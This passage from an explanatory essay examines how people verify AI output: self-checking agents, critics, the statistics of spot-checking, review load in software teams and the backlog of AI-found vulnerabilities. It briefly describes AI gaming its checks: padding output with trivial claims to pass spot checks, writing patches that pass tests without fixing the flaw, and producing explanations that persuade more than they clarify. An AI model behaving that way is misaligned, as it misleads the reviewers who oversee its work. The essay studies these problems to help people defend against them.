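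Liu reports that OSVerify found an error in a number theory paper that three other AI systems, some running stronger models, had missed across 12 rounds of review. It also found mistakes in each of 11 preprints from OpenAI. Liu chose these cases from the group's own work, and they don't show how many real errors OSVerify misses or how many false ones it reports. If both agents run on the same model, the validator may also reject a real error for the same reason that the author made it.

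### Agents that check their own work

In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured how well agents already criticise their own work. They ran ten agents on tasks that involve typing commands into a computer. For each run, they rebuilt the agent's first complete solution, tested it officially and compared the result with the agent's own verdict.

The agents checked their work more than 99 percent of the time, but they detected only 61 percent of their wrong solutions and repaired about half of those. Checks that reported an error were right 93 percent of the time, but only 52 percent of solutions were correct when a check found no error. Checking was still useful, since success rates rose by an average of 25 percentage points between the first complete solution and the last.

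The 93 percent would not hold for the hospital's table, where errors are far rarer. The agents approved about 90 percent of their own correct solutions. At the same rates, a self-check of the hospital's 400 cells would flag two or three of the four errors along with nearly 40 correct cells, so about one in 16 flagged cells would be wrong.

Asking a model how sure it is doesn't solve the problem. Zhu and colleagues rewrote the answers a model was least confident about so that they sounded uncertain. This helped raters no more than making every answer sound uncertain, because the models' confidence was often a poor guide to whether their answers were right.

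### When a critic helps a person and when it takes over

A critic adds to a person's hit rate only if she keeps looking where it is silent. Her hit rate with its help is:

H = c · j + (1 − c) · u

Here c is the critic's hit rate, j is the share of correctly flagged errors that she confirms, and u is her hit rate on the errors it didn't flag. Suppose the critic catches 61 percent of errors, like the agents, and she confirms 95 percent of those. If she catches 63 percent of the remaining errors, the rate at which Panko's students caught errors in their spreadsheets, her total rises to about 83 percent. If she looks only at flagged cells, her total is 58 percent, lower than the 63 percent she would catch without a critic. The critic improves her total if she catches at least 13 percent of the errors it misses. That may be hard, because those errors are probably the subtle ones.

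She also has to be able to judge the objection. If it says "This is the interim figure, and the final one is on page 9", she can settle the matter by looking at that page. "This value is probably wrong" gives her nothing to check, so she will just adopt the critic's decision. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, a stronger model checked each factual claim in an explanation and marked the doubtful ones, and AI raters then judged the answers more accurately. The raters had no source to consult, so they presumably improved by trusting the stronger model's verdict.

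That can be sensible if the critic is better than the person. But the hospital should then measure the critic's hit rate and stop counting the statistician as a second check. To find out whether she does provide a second check, the hospital could plant some errors that the critic misses and some false objections, and see whether she catches the errors and rejects the objections.

### Easier to check or just more convincing

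Approval ratings can't distinguish a model whose work is easier to check from one whose work is more convincing, because both get more approval. The hospital needs outputs it already knows to be right or wrong, and it needs to measure how people judge both kinds before and after training:

| Effect of training | Hit rate on wrong outputs | False alarms on right outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Easier to check | Rises | Stay level or fall |
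| More convincing | Falls | Fall |
| More suspicious readers | Rises | Rise |

Zhu and colleagues' measure uses the same principle. They divide answers into four groups, according to whether the answer is right and whether raters judged it correctly without an explanation. They then calculate the raters' accuracy in each group when they see the explanation, and average the four results with equal weight. A rater who accepts every answer scores 50 percent, even if the model is nearly always right.

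The result also depends on which errors the hospital uses. Planting the same errors in tables from the old and new versions of its AI tests whether the new version's quotations and notes make a given error easier to see. Using each version's own errors also captures the selection effect, because the new version may make subtler errors. Wen and colleagues took a middle approach by comparing only questions that both versions had answered wrongly, so a shift towards harder questions can't explain their result.

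The reviewers should have the same amount of time for both versions and not know which is which. The hospital would need about 180 errors from each version for the difference between a 60 percent and a 70 percent hit rate to be even twice its standard error, so it would have to plant most of the errors.

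## How checking effort grows with the size of the output

Reviewers can catch errors only in the parts they read. A busy reviewer might check 40 of the 400 values in a hospital's table, find nothing wrong and approve them all. How reliable her approval is depends on the size of the table, how many errors it contains and how good she is at spotting them.

### What a passed check is worth

*More Claims, Less Evidence* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) calculates what a reviewer can conclude when an output with n claims passes a check. Suppose f of the claims are false, and the reviewer checks b claims chosen at random. The output passes if she finds nothing wrong. Assume at first that she recognises every false claim she reads.

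If two claims are false, the first escapes her if it is among the n − b claims she leaves unread. The second must then be among the other n − b − 1 unread claims. The chance that the faulty output passes is therefore:

q = (n − b)/n × (n − b − 1)/(n − 1)

Each further false claim adds another fraction, with 1 less on the top and bottom. A sound output always passes. If p is the probability that the output was sound before the check, Bayes' rule gives:

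P(sound, given a pass) = p / (p + (1 − p) · q)

If a faulty output has 10 claims, 2 of them false, and a reviewer checks 5 at random, the probability q of missing both false claims is 5/10 × 4/9, or 0.22. If the output was as likely to be sound as faulty before the check, finding no errors raises the probability that it is sound from 0.5 to 0.82. With 80 claims, and still 2 false and 5 checked, q is 75/80 × 74/79, or 0.88, and finding no errors raises the probability only to 0.53.

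| Claims in the output | Faulty output passes (2 false) | Sound, given a pass (2 false) | Sound, given a pass (a fifth false) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22% | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 20 | 55% | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| 40 | 76% | 0.57 | 0.77 |
| 80 | 88% | 0.53 | 0.76 |

Bańka and Chudziak also simulated these checks with claims from fact-checking benchmarks and got nearly the same figures. The simulations used the benchmarks' labels in place of a reviewer's judgments, so they confirm the arithmetic but don't show how well real reviewers would do.

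As the simulated outputs grew from 10 to 80 claims, the share that passed rose from 61 to 94 percent. A manager who tracked only the pass rate would think quality was improving. An AI could also raise its pass rate by padding its output with true but trivial claims, and training that rewards passing spot checks might encourage this.

The assurance a reviewer needs depends on the stakes. If accepting a faulty output does four times as much harm as accepting a sound one does good, she should accept only when the probability that it is sound is at least 0.8. Suppose the output is equally likely to be sound or to contain two false claims. To reach 0.8, she would have to check 5 claims out of 10, or 40 out of 80, and find no errors. To reach 0.9, she would have to check 7 out of 10, or 53 out of 80.

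### Why the sample has to grow

The chance that a given false claim is in the sample is b/n, so what matters is the share of the output she checks. When errors are few:

q ≈ (1 − b/n)^f

If the output doubles, she has to double the number of checks to keep q the same, unless the number of errors grows too. In that case, a larger f makes up for a smaller b/n. The next table gives the number of values a perfect reviewer must check for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one error.

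| Values in the table | Checks needed if 4 are wrong | Checks needed if 1 percent are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 211 | 211 |
| 4,000 | about 2,100 | about 290 |
| 400,000 | about 211,000 | about 300 |

The last column covers only finding one error, which can leave many others in place. A sample of 300 from the largest table would contain only about three of its 4,000 errors.

A 50 percent prior probability of being flawless is also too high for a long output. If each of the hospital's 400 values independently has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, only 1.8 percent of such tables are flawless. If a perfect reviewer checks 40 values and finds them all correct, the probability that the whole table is flawless is still only 2.7 percent. An estimate of how many errors remain and how much harm they could do would be more useful to the hospital.

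### When the reviewer misses errors

Real reviewers overlook some of the errors they read. If a reviewer's hit rate is h, the chance that she finds none of the errors is:

q ≈ (1 − h · b/n)^f

For the hospital's four errors, this gives:

| What she reads | Hit rate | Finds none of the four | Finds all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 random values | 100% | 66% | 0.01% |
| 40 random values | 63% | 77% | Almost never |
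| All 400 values | 63% | 2% | 16% |

Panko's students found 63 percent of the errors in a spreadsheet. A reviewer with that hit rate who reads the whole table will almost certainly find at least one of its four errors, but she will miss an average of 1.5. If some errors are harder to see than others and her average hit rate is the same, her chance of finding all four is below 16 percent.

An imperfect hit rate also limits how much a reader can learn from any pass. Suppose an output is equally likely to be sound or to contain one false claim. If a reader checks all of it and finds nothing, the probability that it is sound rises only to 0.73. A second reader with the same hit rate would raise it to 0.88 if the two missed errors independently, but people in Panko's groups tended to miss the same errors.

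She may also mark correct values as wrong. With a false alarm rate of 5 percent, she would do so at least once in 40 correct values 87 percent of the time. The hospital should therefore reject a table only after someone has confirmed the error in the trial report.

How she draws the sample also matters. To check 40 random cells, she would have to open 17 or 18 of the 20 reports. She could instead check all 20 values from each of two reports, which is about as likely to catch an error if the four errors are in four different trials. But if the AI misread one report and made all four errors there, checking only two reports would miss them 90 percent of the time.

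### Spending a fixed budget

Suppose the reviewer has time for about 40 checks. Random sampling is one of the least effective ways to find the four errors:

| What she checks | Wrong values she reads, on average |
|---|---|
| 40 random cells | 0.4 |
| Both columns of deaths | 1 |
| About 40 cells that the AI flagged in its own work | 2 to 3 |
| About 8 cells where two extractions differ | 3 to 4 |

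The third row uses the self-checking rates that Luo and colleagues measured for agents doing computer tasks. The fourth is based on the assumption that at most a fifth of the errors have a cause that both extractions share. She would also have to recognise the errors when she read them.

A reviewer who checks only the columns of deaths is weighting her effort by the stakes. She catches only one of the table's four errors, but that error makes the drug appear to save nobody in one trial. The other three stay in the table, including the swapped digits in the sample size.

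Weighting checks by doubt works only as well as the warning signs. In *Risk Is Not Review Value* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026), half of 720 answers were wrong and there was time to review only 144. Reviewing at random left 80 percent of the wrong answers unread, while starting with the riskiest-looking answers left about 60 percent. That is close to the best possible, because 144 reviews can cover only 40 percent of 360 wrong answers. The errors were artificial and extremely common, so the ranking would probably do much worse on a table with four errors in 400.

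Park and colleagues then ranked the answers by risk, severity and how easily they could be corrected from the source. The new queue contained about as many wrong answers as the previous one, but a program could correct 102 of them from the source, up from 43. In one run, the queue included 93 percent of the wrong numbers and none of the claims that overstated how widely a finding applied. The errors left unread were also more serious on the researchers' scale. The hospital may get the same result if it rewards reviewers for the number of corrections they make.

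A targeted search finds more errors, but it can't show how common they are in the rest of the output. To estimate the error rate, *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) groups answers by the model's stated confidence and checks a random sample from each group. The models were often badly overconfident, but the estimate is still valid because it uses confidence only to form the groups.

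Checking 200 of GPT-5.5's answers in this way, with proportionally more checks for larger groups, estimated its accuracy with a typical error of 2.5 percentage points. With the same number of checks for every group, the typical error was 4.6 points. An ordinary random sample of 200 would have a typical error of about 2.8 points, so grouping the answers reduced the error only slightly, even with proportional checks.

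Choi and colleagues also tested whether an AI judge could replace some of the human checks. People first have to measure the judge's mistakes, which takes so many checks that only 6 of 56 pairings of a model and a judge saved any human work on a set of text questions, and none did on questions with images. Choosing human checks more cleverly may not save much either. The audits in *Who Should Verify?* (Bui and Mai, 2026), designed to help a team choose among AI reviewers, needed 6.9 percent fewer answer checks than the best fixed order on general-knowledge questions and 1.2 percent fewer on numerical reports.

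The same number of checks covers a larger share of a shorter output. If the hospital drops half of the table's columns because nobody uses them, 40 checks cover 20 percent of the table instead of 10. Reviewers may also read a shorter output more carefully, since *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that large code changes make reviewers worse at detecting defects. But splitting the table into ten small ones doesn't reduce the work if all ten still need checking, and removing a column that someone needs creates an omission.

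Reading only the disagreements leaves the most time for other checks. The reviewer could settle the eight conflicts, check the 20 deaths in the treated groups, and use her last 12 checks to extend the hospital's long-run random sample of cells where the two extractions agree. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) recommends a similar mix for auditing whether researchers understand the work their AI systems produce. It suggests selecting some audits at random to track trends, and using warning signs to find problems early when failures are rare.

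### When a sample is enough

Factories have long used acceptance sampling, in which an inspector tests some items from a batch and accepts the whole batch if few enough are defective. The method suits AI outputs that consist of many similar items, provided a few errors do little harm. Suppose an AI sorts 40,000 answers to a patient survey into categories, and a reviewer checks 300 of them at random and finds no errors. If she catches every error she sees, she can be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below about 1 percent. If she catches only 63 percent of them, she can be equally confident only that the error rate is below about 1.6 percent. Either error rate would hardly change the survey's averages if the errors are scattered at random.

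Some systems accept a few errors, as sampling does, but also look for doubtful cases and refer them to people. *VERA-8B* (2026) describes a model that assesses audit risks in company filings. In a test on 310 filings, it referred 52 to people and handled the other 258 automatically. It got five of those 258 wrong, an error rate of 1.94 percent. A firm could accept that rate if it only wants to decide which companies to look at first, but it would be unacceptable to an auditor who signs off on one of the five.

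Acceptance sampling fails when a single error can ruin the output. A perfect reviewer who reads 10 percent of a treatment protocol has a 10 percent chance of finding the one wrong dose, and would need to read 95 percent of it for a 95 percent chance. A reviewer who catches only 63 percent of the errors she reads can't reach 95 percent alone, even by reading everything. She needs a second extraction, a machine check or an artifact that makes the error easier to see.

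Sampling the entries in a table also misses data that the table omits. In the experiment by Gartlehner and colleagues, missing items were the most common error, both when people extracted the data and when they checked an AI's extraction. To find these omissions, the reviewer has to sample trial reports and look for data that the table leaves out.

### The burden of checking

Karen Feigh, a cognitive engineer at Georgia Tech, describes a "verification burden" in *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (2026), an article republished by the Kansas Press Association. People usually know when they have finished writing something, but checkers don't know whether it contains an error, where the error might be or what it would look like, so they have no clear stopping point. Finding an error also leads to more correcting and rechecking, and the more work a correction takes, the less likely people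 are to make it. When checkers find nothing, the time can feel wasted, which makes them less careful next time.

Feigh cites a randomised trial in which experienced software developers took 19 percent longer with AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them faster. The tools dated from early 2025, and Feigh doesn't claim that checking always adds this much time.

Later measurements show larger gains in output and a heavier load on reviewers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 proposed changes, from January 2024 to April 2026, at a software company that told its engineers to double the number of code changes they completed with AI. Output per developer roughly doubled after ten months. The total number of proposed changes grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to only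 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to handle.

| Share of proposed changes with | Before the AI push | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, but approved about twice as many without comment. Changes the company had labelled as AI-written took about 20 percent longer to go from the first human review to completion than other changes of similar size by the same author.

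Yet the share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, and AI-written changes were no more likely to need a quick bug fix. Perhaps the automated reviews caught enough errors, or perhaps much of the earlier human review had caught little. He and his colleagues warn that these measures miss defects that take longer to surface.

Faros, a company that sells engineering software, reports bigger problems. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites Faros figures from 2025 in which teams that used AI heavily completed 98 percent more changes and review time rose by 91 percent. Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026), based on 22,000 developers, reports a fivefold increase in median review time, 31 percent more changes going through without review, and 54 percent more bugs per developer. Faros has a commercial interest in these problems, and its figures don't show how much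 of the increase AI caused.

In public code, by contrast, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* that the share of completed AI-written changes without human review fell from over 50 percent in mid-2025 to about 14 percent in early 2026, close to the share for human-written code. But the study treats a developer's review of her own agent's code as human review. AI-written code gets more or less independent review than human-written code depending on whether she counts as an independent reviewer or as the author.

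The extra checking doesn't fall equally on everyone. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (Xu, Medappa and colleagues, 2025) studied Microsoft's open-source projects after GitHub Copilot, an early AI coding assistant, launched in 2021. Core developers reviewed 6.5 percent more code and their own contributions fell by 19 percent, while less active contributors submitted more.

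Authors can do some of this work themselves. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 239 people with experience of code review. Respondents wanted a limited change, a reason for it, evidence that it worked and a person who would answer questions and maintain it, but they did not reject AI-written code as such. When these things are missing, reviewers are left with work that Rahman and colleagues call "reviewability debt".

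Some artifacts may not save reviewers much time if the reviewers don't trust them. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) asked 239 respondents to rank eight review activities by time spent. Running the code themselves ranked about one place higher for AI-written changes, while writing feedback ranked lower.

### Thousands of unchecked software flaws

In security, AI systems find possible flaws faster than people can confirm and fix them. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, uses the company's Mythos model to search important software for them. By October, Anthropic had found over 29,000 possible flaws in open-source projects but reviewed only about 6,000 by hand. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says the bottleneck is human capacity to validate findings.

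VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public ledger on November 2, of which 217 were marked as fixed. In the previous two months, the ledger had gained nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes. It also had about 1,700 duplicates, partly because other people can find and fix a flaw while the report waits.

These figures exaggerate the shortage of fixes. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that the ledger covers only open-source software, so it omits flaws that companies such as Microsoft find and fix in their own products. VulnCheck itself traced 442 published vulnerabilities to Anthropic, about twice as many as the ledger lists as fixed.

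Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, describes the work of handling each report in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026). Early AI reports were often nonsense, with invented functions and crashes that never happened. By autumn 2026 most were well written and technically sound, but many described ordinary bugs rather than security flaws. Assessing a report takes hours to days, and better reports take longer, so more accurate AI has increased the work per report. The fix itself is usually quick. By VulnCheck's count, of 34 reports to curl from Anthropic's new scanning service, the project had confirmed six as vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and rejected 19.

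When an AI writes the fixes, people have to check those too. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had two models from earlier in 2026 repair six serious flaws under varying conditions. The models seldom fixed a flaw completely without changing the rest of the program's behaviour, and some patches passed the tests without removing the cause of the flaw. In *Bugmageddon?*, Hendrix and Faler (2026) report that Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to install fixes, and that a series of outages in November suggested hurried fixes were breaking things.

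### Where checking stayed cheaper

Checking can still take about half as long as doing the work. *Creating efficiencies in the extraction of data from randomized trials*, a 2021 study, timed reviewers on 75 trials. Extracting the data by hand took a median of 16.4 minutes per trial, and a second person needed 8.0 minutes to verify it. Reviewing and correcting the output of an older text-mining tool took 13.8 minutes, so the tool saved little compared with one person working alone. But if the tool had replaced the first of the two people, the total time would have fallen from 32.3 hours to 17.9.

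Language models have probably improved on this. Gartlehner and colleagues' AI-assisted teams saved a median of 41 minutes per study, although the researchers had trouble tracking time consistently. *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction* (2026) describes a larger planned test of a newer model on 100 trials, but its outcomes don't include time.

Even when checking is faster than doing the work, it limits how much AI can speed up the work. If checking a value takes half as long as extracting it, people who check everything can at most double their output, however fast the AI becomes. Machine checking can avoid this limit. Huiberts accepted the disproof of the Hirsch conjecture because of its Lean certificate, so a longer proof would have taken more computer time but no more of hers. The hospital's recalculation script could test 400,000 values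 as easily as 400, and the statistician would still have only about 30 definitions and rules to read. However, people would have to examine whatever the script flagged, and that work would grow with the table.
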